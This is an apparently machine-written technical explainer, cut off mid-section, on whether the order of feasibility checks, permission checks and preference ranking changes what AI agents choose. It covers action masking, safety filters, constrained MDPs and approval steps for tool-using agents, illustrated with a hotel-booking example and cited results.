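# Does the order of feasibility, permission and preference checks change what agents do?

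## Three checks and three ways to arrange them

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes its situation, chooses an action and observes the result. Examples include self-driving cars and language models that book travel through websites. An agent's choice depends on which actions are possible (feasibility), which are allowed (permission) and which best serve its objective (preference). Designers can put these checks in different orders or merge some of them into a single score. The arrangement can change which action the agent takes, but doesn't always.

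A *feasibility check* tests whether the agent can carry out an action in its present situation. A *permission check* tests whether a rule, a safety limit or an overseer allows the action. A *preference ranking* orders the options by how well they serve the agent's objective. For example, a driver looking for a parking space near the office finds that the garage is full, so it fails the feasibility check. The fire lane is empty, but the law forbids parking there, so it fails the permission check. Two legal spaces remain, and the driver ranks the one nearer the door first because the objective is a short walk.

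Feasibility and permission are easy to treat as one check. Jon Elster's chapter *Desires and Opportunities* (1989) explains human action as the result of two successive filters. Physical, economic, legal and psychological constraints first reduce all conceivable actions to an "opportunity set", and some mechanism, such as rational choice, then picks from that set. Putting laws and physical obstacles in the same filter is often good enough for explaining what people do, but a designer has to separate them because the two checks fail differently. A driver who overlooks that the garage is full wastes a few minutes, while one who overlooks the fire-lane sign parks in the fire lane, since nothing physical prevents it.

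### One booking under three designs

Suppose a software agent books hotel rooms for a company's employees, and scores each option by how well it suits the traveller.

| Option | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | sold out |
| B | 9 | available, but against company rules |
| C | 7 | available and allowed |
| D | 4 | available and allowed |
| E (book nothing) | 0 | always available and allowed |

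In a *filter-then-rank* design, the agent removes infeasible and forbidden options first, then picks the best of what remains. It strikes out A and B, compares C, D and E, and books C.

In a *rank-then-filter* design, the agent first picks or shortlists its favourites, and a check then passes, blocks or alters them. The result depends on how far down the ranking the agent goes. If it continues until something passes, A and B fail and C passes, so it books the same room as before (the next section explains when this agreement is guaranteed). If it submits only its top two, both fail, and it takes its *fallback action*, the thing it does (such as braking or doing nothing) when the check blocks every proposal. Here the fallback is E, which leaves the traveller without a room even though C was available and allowed.

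Moving the feasibility check is enough to change the outcome here. If the agent had dropped the sold-out A before drawing up its shortlist, the top two would have been B and C, and it would have booked C. The permission check is the same in both cases and comes at the same point.

A *penalty design* lowers the score of unwanted actions instead of forbidding them. A penalty can't make A available, so I assume a feasibility check has already removed it. With a penalty of 1, B scores 8 and still beats C. With a penalty of 3, B scores 6 and the agent books C. The switch comes at 2, the gap between B and C. The penalty needed therefore depends on which other rooms are available. If C sells out as well, the best allowed room is D, with a value of 4, and the penalty has to exceed 5 to keep the agent from booking B. A penalty of 3 would then lead to a forbidden booking. A later section discusses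 how to set the penalty.

### Agents that act more than once

The hotel agent makes a single decision, but most research on these designs concerns agents that act repeatedly, with each action affecting later options. The standard model is the *Markov decision process*. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) defines it as a set of *states*, a set of *actions*, a rule giving the probability of each next state for every state and action, a *reward* (a number the agent receives at each step), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The state includes everything about the present situation that affects what happens next.

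A *policy*, written π, gives the probability of choosing each action in each state. The *value function* of a policy is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it starts in state *s* and follows that policy:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t) \,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right]$$

Reinforcement learning is the trial-and-error search for a policy with high expected return. Preference ranking in this setting scores each action by its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to, so an action with no immediate reward can still rank first.

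The permission check must also consider what can happen after an action. Krasowski and colleagues write the check as a function φ(*s*, *a*) that returns 1 if it can verify the action as safe and 0 otherwise. To be verified, an action must lead only to safe states from which at least one further action keeps the system safe. A car heading for a wall at full speed from ten metres away has not yet hit anything, but it can no longer stop in time, so the check should have rejected an earlier action. The function may reject some safe actions, but it never approves an unsafe one, provided that the model behind it covers everything the real system might do.

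### A limit on every action and a limit on the average

Many researchers write permission into the model in another way. A *constrained Markov decision process* attaches a cost to each action alongside its reward, and asks for the policy with the highest expected reward whose expected total cost stays within a budget *B*:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t c(s_t,a_t)\right] \le B$$

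The *cost budget* *B* is the largest expected total cost that the policy may incur. Some versions discount the costs too. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) count a limit on expected total cost among the most popular ways to state a safety requirement. They say it is popular because total cost has the same mathematical form as total reward, so the same methods handle both.

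A much stricter alternative is to limit every action, so that *c*(*s*, *a*) must stay at or below some threshold at every step. Suppose that the hotel agent makes 100 bookings a month from the same list, that *c* is 1 for each booking of B, and that the monthly budget for *c* is 5. Its best plan is to book B five times and C 95 times, for a total value of 710. Under a limit of zero on every action, it books C every time and gets 700. The budget therefore permits five violations a month, and the agent has a reason to use all five.

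The budget also doesn't restrict when the agent breaks the rule. An agent that books B all 100 times in one month out of twenty, and never in the other nineteen, has an average cost of 5 and an average value of 710, the same as the agent that breaks the rule five times every month. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) makes the general point that even an optimal policy can meet the aggregate constraint while individual runs violate the underlying condition. The *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) gives the example of an industrial process with a maximum temperature. Each step into the overheated region carries a high cost, and the budget keeps the expected cost low over many runs, but it does not prohibit any particular run from overheating.

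Whether this is acceptable depends on the harm. Limiting the average makes sense for fuel use or wear, where a good day can offset a bad one. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give two cases where good days cannot make up for a failure. A car must avoid collisions at every moment, and a robot holding a glass may let go only when the glass stands on a stable surface. Wachi and colleagues also list an intermediate requirement that total cost stay within budget in every run, with probability 1. That would rule out the month with 100 forbidden bookings but still allow five every month.

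A designer can turn a budget into per-action limits. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, divides the remaining budget by the number of remaining steps, tightens the resulting limit in dense or changeable traffic, and replaces any proposed action whose cost exceeds the limit. If every action stays within its limit, the total stays within budget, apart from a little numerical slack. The method needs a fallback action that is itself within the limit, and it suits costs that come in degrees, such as closeness to other cars. The hotel agent's costs are all or nothing, and plain division gives a limit of 5/100 = 0.05 at the start of the month. That blocks B until the last few bookings, when the unspent budget would let it through.

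In four simulated driving tasks, Tomashevskiy's check cut the average collision rate of an already trained policy from 0.0822 to 0.0069. But the policy without the check had no cost budget, so the experiment measures the benefit of adding a check to an unconstrained agent. It does not compare a per-action limit with a limit on the average.

### Where the designs appear

In reinforcement learning, filter-then-rank usually takes the form of *action masking*: barred actions get probability zero before the agent chooses. Rank-then-filter takes the form of a *safety filter*, sometimes called a shield, which inspects each proposed action and overrides it if it would lead to a violation. The override can be an *action replacement*, which swaps the blocked action for a fixed or randomly drawn safe one, or an *action projection*, which swaps it for the nearest permitted one. Projection needs a measure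 of distance, and as Krasowski and colleagues note, a set of separate options may not have one. The nearest safe steering angle is easy to find, but it is much less clear which hotel is nearest to B. Control engineers often use projection, letting an ordinary controller propose a command and then solving for the smallest correction that satisfies a safety condition.

The word "shield" can cover both orders. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, defines a pre-shield as a function that takes the history and the current observation and returns a set of allowed actions. A post-shield also takes the agent's proposed action and returns the action to execute. An agent behind a pre-shield must therefore be able to choose from a set of options, whereas an agent behind a post-shield only needs to propose an action.

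Penalty designs act mainly during training. Zhao and colleagues describe methods that subtract from the reward a weighted sum of the amounts by which costs exceed their limits. Often the weight is a *Lagrange multiplier*, which the training procedure raises while the policy exceeds its limit and lowers otherwise. This is a common way to solve a constrained Markov decision process, so constraints are often implemented as penalties. The agent remains free to try any action, and Krasowski and colleagues point out that it can therefore behave unsafely early in training and ends up with no formal guarantee. However, the designer needs no explicit model of the environment. Wachi and colleagues mention the same approach in the training of language models, where Safe RLHF balances the helpfulness of answers against their harmfulness.

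Language-model agents act by calling tools, such as a search function, a command line or a booking system. The Model Context Protocol, a specification for connecting models to tools, recommends that applications show users which tools the model can see and always let a human deny a call. A permission check can therefore act on the list of tools or on the call itself. Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, does both. A rule that denies a whole tool removes it from the model's context. A narrower rule, such as one against deletion commands, leaves the tool in place and blocks matching calls when the model attempts them. The program asks the user to approve some actions. If the user refuses and gives a reason, the model receives the reason and carries on, like the hotel agent moving down its list. If the user refuses without comment in the main conversation, the program stops the turn.

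Approval steps of this kind are rank-then-filter. In an example from *Guardrails and human review*, OpenAI's guide to its software for building agents, the model decides to cancel a customer's order, and the run pauses until someone approves or rejects the cancellation. *Faramesh* (2026) describes a minimal permission check that returns only permit, defer or deny. It doesn't rank actions or suggest alternatives, so if it refuses B, the agent has to find C by itself.

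Other proposals for agent software filter options before ranking them. In *Brain API* (2026), policies set hard constraints, and the ranking only expresses preferences among the candidates that meet them. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) gives an example of choosing among three computing providers. The provider with the best fit, 0.94, is removed before ranking because the request requires processing in another region. The table marks this provider as not "feasible", although it could do the job and only a rule excludes it. This usage is standard in constrained optimisation, where a "feasible" policy is one that satisfies the constraints.

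A single system can also combine designs. Li (2026), in *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints*, tests a tool-calling agent that removes every unauthorised call before ranking and checks authorisation again just before execution, so predicted benefit can't override a lack of authorisation. Li treats business risk as a penalty on the score instead. For example, an agent may have the authority to close a support ticket and still do harm by closing it without current approval. By default, an unsafe outcome subtracts 2 from the score and a verified success adds 1. Doing nothing is always an option and scores 0, so it ranks above any call that is certain to end unsafely, but a call with only a small risk of harm can still rank first.

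## When the order makes no difference

The order of the checks does not affect a single decision if three conditions hold. The feasibility and permission checks must be exact yes-or-no tests, applied to each option separately. The ranking of two options must not depend on which other options are available. No shortlist may cut off the ranking before an option has passed both tests. Every order then selects the best option that is both feasible and permitted, if one exists.

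### A single decision

Let *M* be the menu, *F* the set of feasible options, *P* the set of permitted ones, and *u*(*a*) the value of option *a*. Removing the infeasible options and then the forbidden ones leaves the options that belong to all three sets. Removing them in the opposite order leaves the same options. A filter-then-rank agent therefore picks

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \,\in\, M \cap F \cap P} u(a)$$

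A rank-then-filter agent starts at the top of the full ranking and stops at the first option that passes both checks. Every option ranked above it failed a check, so that option is *a\**. The same reasoning covers an agent that checks feasibility before ranking and permission afterwards. In the hotel example, where A is sold out and company rules forbid B, all six orders of the three steps lead to C. If two options tie, the agent also needs a fixed tie-breaking rule.

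Economists have asked the same question about shoppers who narrow down a menu in several steps. Emenuga (2023), in *Filtering Down to Size*, proves that any number of filters give the same result in any order if each one always keeps or always drops a given option, whatever else is on the menu. "Only cars that do at least 30 miles per gallon" is such a filter, but "the first few books that come to the librarian's mind" is not. Someone who asks for fiction and then for the first three titles gets three novels, while someone who asks for the first three titles and then keeps the fiction may get only one, or none. Emenuga also states the converse, that two filters give the same result in either order only if both treat each option independently of the others. That is too strong, because a filter that removes nothing can go before or after any other without changing the result.

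It is easy to overlook the condition that removing an option must not change how the others are ranked. Suppose a traveller always wants the second-cheapest room, the rooms cost $80, $100 and $120, and a rule forbids the $80 room. The order of the checks then changes which room the agent books, even though the permission check makes no mistake. If the agent ranks all three rooms first, it books the $100 room, which is allowed. If it removes the forbidden room first, the $120 room becomes the second cheapest, and the agent books that instead.

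### Agents that act repeatedly

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that the order can also make no difference to the best result an agent can achieve over many steps, if the permission check looks far enough ahead.

They start from a set of failure states that the agent must never enter. The best policy is the one with the highest expected discounted reward among those that satisfy

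$$\Pr\left[s_t \text{ is not a failure state, for all } t\right] = 1$$

This is a constrained Markov decision process with a cost budget of exactly zero, so it rules out even rare violations. The *maximal safe set*, written Ω\*, contains every state from which some policy can avoid failure for ever. The car from the previous section, which can no longer stop before the wall, is already outside Ω\*. In a state *s* inside Ω\*, the permitted actions are those that can lead only to states in Ω\*:

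$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s) = \{a : \text{every possible next state lies in } \Omega^*\}$$

A *perfect filter* is a function φ(*s*, *a*) that takes the proposed action and returns the one to execute. It leaves every action in this permitted set unchanged and replaces any other action with a permitted one. It is also called least restrictive because it never blocks a permitted action. The replacement must be safe, but it doesn't have to be a good action.

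Oh and colleagues then treat the filter as part of the agent's environment. The agent may propose anything, and it receives the reward and the next state that result from the executed action. They call this the *filtered* process, and their theorem has three parts:

- The system never leaves Ω\* during training, whatever the agent proposes.
- A learning algorithm that converges on ordinary Markov decision processes with bounded rewards also converges on the filtered one.
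- A policy whose value is within ε of the best in the filtered process is, when run through the same filter, within ε of the best safe policy in the original problem.

The third part is the one that concerns order, and its proof resembles the one-step argument. For any estimate *V* of the value of future states,

$$\sup_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \left\{ r(s,\phi(s,a)) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(s')] \right\} = \sup_{a \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)} \left\{ r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(s')] \right\}$$

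where *s'* is the state that follows the executed action and "sup" is the highest attainable value. On the left the agent ranks all proposals and the filter acts afterwards. On the right the agent ranks only the permitted actions. The two sides are equal because the filter's possible outputs are exactly the permitted actions. Applying either side repeatedly, starting from any bounded *V*, converges to a single value function, the optimal one for that arrangement. Since the two operations are identical, so are the optimal values.

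The left side scores each proposal by the action that results after filtering. Suppose the hotel agent's filter replaces B with E, which is to book nothing. Proposing B then earns 0 instead of 9, while proposing C earns 7, so C is the best proposal. A poor replacement does no lasting damage, because the agent can learn to propose the best safe action itself.

The same argument shows that an overly strict filter can lower performance without making the order matter. With any fixed filter, the best possible result is the same as the best result from choosing directly among the actions that the filter can output. If a filter blocks C by mistake, the best available booking is D, whether the agent filters before ranking or proposes first and learns from the corrections.

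### Why earlier work found a cost

Several earlier papers reported that filtering reduces performance. Part of the disagreement is about what the filtered agent should be compared with. An agent that must book C earns 7, while an agent free to break the rule earns 9, and every arrangement that enforces the rule loses that difference. Oh and colleagues compare the filtered agent with the best agent that keeps the rule, and by that standard the loss can be zero.

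The other part is when the filter is added. Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, studied agents that learn which action they prefer without accounting for the later correction. Moving such an agent's preferred action to the nearest safe one does not, in general, give the best safe action. For Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action in each state, they recommend searching for the best action directly within the safe set, which is filter-then-rank. *FAITH* (2026) makes the same point about a fixed policy with a filter added afterwards. The hotel agent that learned without a filter proposes B and gets E every time.

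The theorem is compatible with the result from Gros and colleagues, although Oh and colleagues cite that work as one source of what they call the misconception that filtering limits performance. Gros and colleagues describe what happens when a filter changes the actions of a policy that is optimal for the unfiltered problem. The theorem covers only a policy that is optimal for the filtered problem, so it guarantees nothing about a policy obtained another way and first filtered in use.

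*Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (2026) gives a worst-case bound for that situation. According to this bound, adding the filter lowers the expected return by at most

$$\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon\,\sqrt{2\bar{\delta}}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here ε is the most that one action can gain or lose compared with the policy's usual behaviour, and δ̄ is an upper limit on how much the filter changes the action probabilities in any state, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. The bound is useful only if the filter changes very little. With γ = 0.99, the loss can't exceed 100ε anyway, and the bound is tighter than that only if δ̄ is below about 0.00005. If the filter ever substitutes an action that the original policy gives zero probability, δ̄ is infinite and the bound doesn't apply.

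### The Safety Gymnasium test

Oh and colleagues tested their recipe in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks for safe reinforcement learning. In the Goal task, a small car with two driven wheels had to reach a goal without touching any of four pillars or crossing a wall. In the Circle task, it had to drive fast along a circle without crossing a wall. They trained each method five times, using a different random seed each time.

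Two of the methods used filters, both of which relied on a fallback policy trained in advance to keep the car safe. The *value-based* filter uses a neural network to assess whether the situation is safe and hands control to the fallback policy if it is not. The *rollout-based* filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and allows the action only if the car stops without a violation. The two baselines had no filter. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) uses a cost budget. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard learning algorithm that also trained the filtered agents, had no explicit constraint, but a violation ended the episode, so the agent could earn no further reward in it.

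The rollout-based filter allowed no violations in either task, while the value-based filter allowed some, though fewer than occurred with either baseline. In the Goal task, both filtered agents reached about the same return, and CPO matched them only when it trained well past the common limit. In the Circle task, the agent with the rollout-based filter had a clearly higher return than all the others, including CPO after its extra training.

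These results show that an agent can learn well behind a filter, but they don't test the theorem closely. Neither filter was perfect. The rollout-based one rejects any action from which its fallback policy can't stop the car within 100 steps, even if a better policy could. Nobody knows the return of the best safe policy in these tasks, so the filtered agents are compared with other learners, and the theorem doesn't predict that they will beat those learners. On the Circle task, where high speed near a wall leads to many crashes, Oh and colleagues suggest that the filter sped up learning by removing the unsafe attempts.

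The common budget of 100,000 steps for Goal and 150,000 for Circle excludes the 2 million steps used to train the fallback policy, and the violation counts cover only the training of the task policy. A filter can serve many tasks in the same environment, which spreads those steps across them, but an agent with a single task would need all 2 million for that task.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem requires training to start inside Ω\* and rewards to be bounded. The environment, rewards and filter must stay the same over time, and the agent must use the same filter in training and deployment. The learning algorithm must meet its usual conditions for convergence, such as trying enough different actions. The theorem covers only the policy that the agent eventually reaches and puts no limit on how long that takes.

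The most demanding assumption is that the designer has a perfect filter. Such a filter would have to determine whether any safe continuation exists after a proposed action. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) notes that a filter can't do this exactly, so it checks a finite number of sampled continuations instead. By the paper's formula, 1,582 samples are enough to give 99.9% confidence, when the filter intervenes, that at most 1% of the continuations it could have sampled were safe. The filter can still block an action whose only safe continuations are in that 1%. How often this happens depends on which continuations the filter tends to sample, so much of the paper is about better sampling.

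Starting inside Ω\* also avoids a case that can occur outside it, where no action is permitted and a filter that looks for the nearest permitted action has nothing to return. *FAITH* points out that projection doesn't identify the least harmful action in that case.

When there are two agents, whether one agent's action is safe can depend on what the other does. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) extended the result to two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Their perfect filter permits an action only if it keeps the player safe against every possible move by the opponent. They prove that if neither player can do better by changing policy in the filtered game, then neither can do better by switching to another *safe* policy in the original game. The guarantee doesn't cover an opponent who takes actions the filter would forbid. In simulated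 matches between four-legged robots racing for each other's touchdown line, their method won more often than eight other safe-learning methods. A robot that fell, left the field or caused a collision lost at once, so unsafe play also reduced its chance of winning.

### Rules that compare options

Whether some rules forbid an option depends on the alternatives. For example, "use the least harmful means that will do the job" forbids an action only if a less harmful one would also do the job. With such rules, the order of the checks can matter even when every check is exact.

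Take three options and a rule that bars an option if another on the menu is less harmful by 2 or more.

| Option | Harm | Value |
|---|---|---|
| x | 2 | 10 |
| y | 1 | 6 |
| z | 0 | 1 |

If an agent applies the rule first, it compares x with z, finds a difference in harm of 2, and removes x. It keeps y, which is only 1 worse than z, and then picks y for its higher value. If the agent first shortlists the top two options by value, it keeps x and y. With z gone, the largest difference in harm is 1, so the rule bars nothing and the agent picks x.

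The shortlist causes the problem here by removing the evidence against x. An agent that ranked the options first but tested each candidate against the original menu would reject x and choose y. So a designer can fix this case by giving the permission check the whole menu.

But the result can depend on whether the whole menu includes infeasible options. Suppose that z, the option that rules out x, is infeasible. If the feasibility check comes first, it removes z, which leaves x permitted, and the agent picks x. If the permission check comes first, z is still on the menu and rules out x, so the agent picks y. The order of the two filters therefore matters even without a shortlist. A rule about avoidable harm presumably means harm that the agent could have avoided, which is a reason to check feasibility first. A designer with a different purpose might want the opposite order.

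Manzini and Mariotti (2007) worked out the theory of such procedures in *Sequentially rationalizable choice*. In their *rational shortlist method*, a decision-maker uses one comparison to eliminate options and a second to choose among the rest, always in the same order. One of their examples is an investor who drops portfolios that are "too risky relative to others available" and then picks the remaining one with the highest expected return.

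Choices made this way can form a cycle. With the harm rule first and value second, the agent picks x over y, y over z, and z over x. No single score for each option can reproduce that pattern. It arises because the harm rule doesn't rank some pairs. If the first comparison always singled out one best option, the second would have no effect. In this example, value does single out one option, so when it comes first, the agent picks x and the harm rule isn't used.

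Manzini and Mariotti also found that a rational shortlist method can produce a pattern of choices exactly when the pattern meets two conditions. First, an option chosen from each of two menus must also be chosen from the two menus combined. Second, if an agent picks x over y when only those two are available, and picks x again from a large menu containing both, it must not pick y from any menu in between. Someone who can observe enough of an agent's choices can therefore test whether it might be using two comparisons in a fixed order, without seeing inside it. For example, an agent that picks one route over each alternative in turn, but rejects it when all the routes are open, can't be using a fixed order of comparisons, however many there are. If the order may vary with the menu, many more patterns become possible, and Manzini and Mariotti left open which ones.

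A shortlist of fixed length can make the order matter even when both comparisons are complete. *On the Welfare (Ir)Relevance of Two-Stage Models* (2024) mentions a model in which a person shortlists the top two options by one ordering and then picks between them by another. Suppose there are four options, and the safer an option is, the less valuable it is. Shortlisting two by value and taking the safer one gives the second most valuable option, while shortlisting two by safety and taking the more valuable one gives the third.

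### The same choice at a different cost

Even where every order leads to the same choice, some orders are cheaper. Suppose that an option must pass two checks, that check 1 costs *c*₁ and passes a share *p*₁ of options, and that check 2 costs *c*₂ and passes a share *p*₂. If the agent stops at the first failure, starting with check 1 costs *c*₁ + *p*₁*c*₂ on average, and starting with check 2 costs *c*₂ + *p*₂*c*₁. Check 1 should come first when

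$$\frac{c_1}{1-p_1} < \frac{c_2}{1-p_2}$$

Each check's ratio is the effort it takes divided by the chance that it rejects the option. If a feasibility test takes 1 unit of effort and passes 80% of options, its ratio is 5. If a human approval takes 10 units and passes 50%, its ratio is 20. Testing feasibility first takes 1 + 0.8 × 10 = 9 units on average, and asking the human first takes 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 10.5.

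The check that takes less effort shouldn't always go first. If the feasibility test passed 99% of options, its ratio would be 100 and it would almost never save the human any work. Asking the human first would then take slightly less total effort, 10.5 against 10.9.

The rule of running checks in rising order of the ratio extends to any number of independent checks, provided an option must pass them all. *Time-critical testing and search problems* (2021) reports that researchers in several fields found the rule independently in the 1960s. *Max-Throughput for (Conservative) k-of-n Testing* (2011) lists later names for it, such as "pipelined filter ordering" and "satisficing search". Finding the order that takes the least effort on average is much harder if the results of the checks depend on each other. Ünlüyurt's *Sequential testing problem* (2025) reports that the general problem is NP-complete,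 which means that no efficient exact method is known. With only two checks, the best order is still easy to find, because the average effort depends only on how often each one passes.

When an agent ranks its options also affects how much work it does. With the figures above, a hotel agent that works down its ranking and tests feasibility first uses 1 unit to rule out A, 11 to rule out B and 11 to clear C, a total of 23. An agent that filters the whole list before ranking uses another 11 to clear D, which it never books. Filtering first makes more sense when ranking takes most of the work, for instance when scoring each option requires a long simulation.

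### When each check takes many measurements

So far, one test has settled each question. In drug development, though, each patient gives only a noisy indication of how well a dose works and how often it causes harm, so researchers have to estimate both. Cai and Kandasamy (2025) studied this problem in *Constrained Best Arm Identification with Tests for Feasibility*. An "arm", a term from slot machines, is an option of unknown quality. The aim is to find the best-performing arm that meets every constraint, with a small chance of error and as few measurements as possible. The experimenter can measure performance and each constraint separately. "Feasible" here includes safety limits that belong to a permission check.

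Halving the gap between two averages quadruples the number of measurements needed to tell them apart. An arm therefore takes few measurements to eliminate on feasibility if it clearly breaks a limit, or on performance if it performs far worse than the best arm. Cai and Kandasamy designed an adaptive method that tests both and drops each arm by whichever test turns out to need fewer measurements. They compared it with two fixed orders on simulated problems with five arms and three constraints. The table shows the number of measurements relative to the adaptive method, averaged over ten runs.

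| Problem | Feasibility first | Performance first | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the worst performer is feasible | 0.58 | 3.09 | 1.00 |
| All arms are feasible | 3.13 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| A mixture | 4.00 | 3.47 | 1.00 |

All the methods found the right arm. A fixed order took somewhat less work when it suited the problem and three to four times as much when it didn't. In the mixed case, neither order suited all the arms.

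Cai and Kandasamy also ran simulations based on a trial of four doses of an arthritis drug and a placebo. They set limits of 50% on adverse events of any kind and 25% on infections. Only the 150 mg dose met both limits. It was effective in 46.5% of patients, compared with 46.9% for the 75 mg dose, which had an adverse event rate of 61.2%. The two doses differ in effectiveness by 0.4 percentage points, while the 75 mg dose exceeds the adverse event limit by 11.2 points. By the inverse-square rule, finding which dose is more effective takes nearly 800 times as many measurements as showing that the 75 mg dose breaks the limit. Cai and Kandasamy left the performance-first method out of their chart because it did so badly.

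In some settings, the experimenter cannot choose whether to check reward or cost first. Bian and Tan (2025), in *Asymptotically Optimal Linear Best Feasible Arm Identification with Fixed Budget*, study problems in which every trial reveals both together, so the experimenter decides only which option to try next.

### When testing needs permission

The cost formula assumes that a check only gathers information, but checks often have other effects. For example, measuring how often a dose harms patients requires giving it to patients, so somebody has to permit the test before it starts. Bian and Tan mention earlier methods that deal with this by testing only options that look safe based on the data so far.

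Software agents can face the same problem. If the hotel agent has to place a hold on room B to find out whether it is available, the feasibility check is already a kind of forbidden booking. Similarly, an agent that tests a password by entering it has logged in if the password works. The permission check has to come before such a test, even if feasibility would come first under the formula. The agent may also need separate permissions to run the test and to act on the result.

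### Conditions that can fail

The results above depend on conditions that real systems often don't meet:

- A shortlist can run out before it reaches an option that is both feasible and permitted, even if one exists further down.
- A comparative rule can give a different verdict once an earlier step has removed some of the options.
- A check without foresight can approve a step after which every continuation is forbidden.
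- An agent that learned without its filter, or with a different one, can keep proposing actions that the filter then replaces with poor ones.
- A check that makes errors can pass a forbidden option, and how often the agent then chooses that option can depend on whether the ranking comes before or after the check.

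## Filtering first: removing options before they are ranked

The most direct way to keep an agent from choosing a forbidden option is to remove that option before the agent chooses. Action masking does this in reinforcement learning, and hiding a tool from a language model, which a later section covers, works the same way. Nothing has to overrule the agent afterwards. However, the system must identify the permitted actions before the agent has selected one, and a mask based only on the current step can let the agent reach situations where no good action is available.

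### How action masking works

An agent with a short list of actions usually has a neural network that scores each action, and a formula (softmax) that turns the scores into probabilities. Masking adds three steps to every decision:

1. Run the permission check φ(*s*, *a*) on every action. The actions that pass form the permitted set.
2. Set the probability of every other action to zero.
3. Divide the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.

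Krasowski and colleagues write the result as

$$\pi_m(a \mid s) = \varphi(s,a)\,\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_{a' \in \mathcal{A}_{\varphi}(s)} \pi(a' \mid s)}$$

where φ is 1 for a permitted action and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over the permitted set. Suppose the hotel agent gives B a probability of 60%, C 30% and D 10%, and the mask removes B. C rises to 75% and D to 25%, so C is still three times as likely as D.

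Programmers usually combine steps 2 and 3 by replacing each barred score with a huge negative number, such as −100,000,000, before applying softmax. Without a mask, training raises a successful action's score and lowers the scores of all the alternatives. Huang and Ontañón (2020) showed in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* that masking leaves the barred action's score unchanged. They also proved that the resulting update is a correct gradient for the masked policy, so masking doesn't break the learning algorithm. But the agent gets no direct information about the barred action, which matters if the rules later change.

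After each step, Q-learning moves its estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of an action's long-run value towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action. With a mask, that maximum must cover only permitted actions:

$$r + \gamma \max_{a' \in \mathcal{A}_{\varphi}(s')} Q(s', a')$$

Suppose the best barred action in the next state has an estimated value of 9 and the best permitted action has 7. An update that used the 9 would overvalue that state, and the agent would seek out situations with attractive options it can never take. Experience would not correct the 9, because the agent never tries the barred action.

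Masking is much harder when actions are continuous. The hotel agent can check five options one at a time, but a steering angle has infinitely many values, so the mask needs a description of the whole permitted range and a way to choose within it. Krasowski and colleagues proposed squeezing the agent's full output range into the permitted range. Their version requires both ranges to be boxes with the same centre. Suppose a car can steer from −30° to 30°, and only angles from −5° to 20° are safe. The largest safe range centred on zero is −5° to 5°, so the mask gives up 15 of the 25 safe degrees. An output of 15° now produces an angle of 2.5°, and the same output will mean something else when the safe range changes. More flexible shapes would waste less of the permitted set but take more computation. (The next section reports how masking did against replacement and projection in their benchmark.)

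### Masking and penalties in a strategy game

The best-known experiment on masking is Huang and Ontañón's, from 2020. They trained agents to gather resources in μRTS, a small real-time strategy game. For each order, the agent names a unit, an action and several details such as a direction. By the paper's count, there are about 2.4 million possible orders on a 4×4 map and about 3.1 billion on a 24×24 map. Typically only two units could usefully take orders, so a random choice of unit was valid 2 times in 16 on the small map and 2 times in 576 on the large one.

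Huang and Ontañón trained some agents with a mask that covered the choice of unit and target, and others with no mask but a penalty of 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 for each invalid order. They also removed the mask from the masked agents after training. A return of 40 counted as solving the task. The table shows average returns over four random seeds, and each row gives the result for the best of the four penalties.

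| Map | Mask | Best penalty | Mask removed after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 33.5 |
| 10×10 | 40.0 | 0.5 | 25.9 |
| 16×16 | 40.0 | 1.0 | 17.3 |
| 24×24 | 40.0 | 0.5 | 17.4 |

On the three larger maps, most of the agents penalized for invalid orders learned to give very few of them but still gathered almost nothing. They learned to avoid invalid orders before they found any useful ones. On the 10×10 map, they took 1.6% to 3.4% of the training period to earn a first reward, compared with 0.05% for the masked agent. The size of the penalty was also hard to get right. On the smallest map, an agent with a penalty of 0.01 solved the task, while one with a penalty of 1 had a return of zero.

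Masking worked better when it applied to learning as well as to choosing. Huang and Ontañón tried a version that chose among valid units but calculated its updates from the unmasked probabilities. On the largest map, it came close to the full return but took 49% of the training period to solve the task, against 18% with proper masking. Its policy also changed far more abruptly between updates.

This experiment tested feasibility rather than permission. An invalid order in μRTS only wastes a step, so the last column of the table looks better than it would for a safety rule. On the 16×16 map, the agents without their mask picked an invalid unit about 165 times per game, in games of at most 200 steps. If the mask had enforced a prohibition, each of those choices could have been a violation.

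### Why a mask must look ahead

A mask for invalid orders can ignore the future, but a mask for safety can't. Take a car that travels at 10 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s². Its stopping distance is

$$\frac{v^2}{2b} = \frac{10^2}{2 \times 5} = 10 \text{ m}$$

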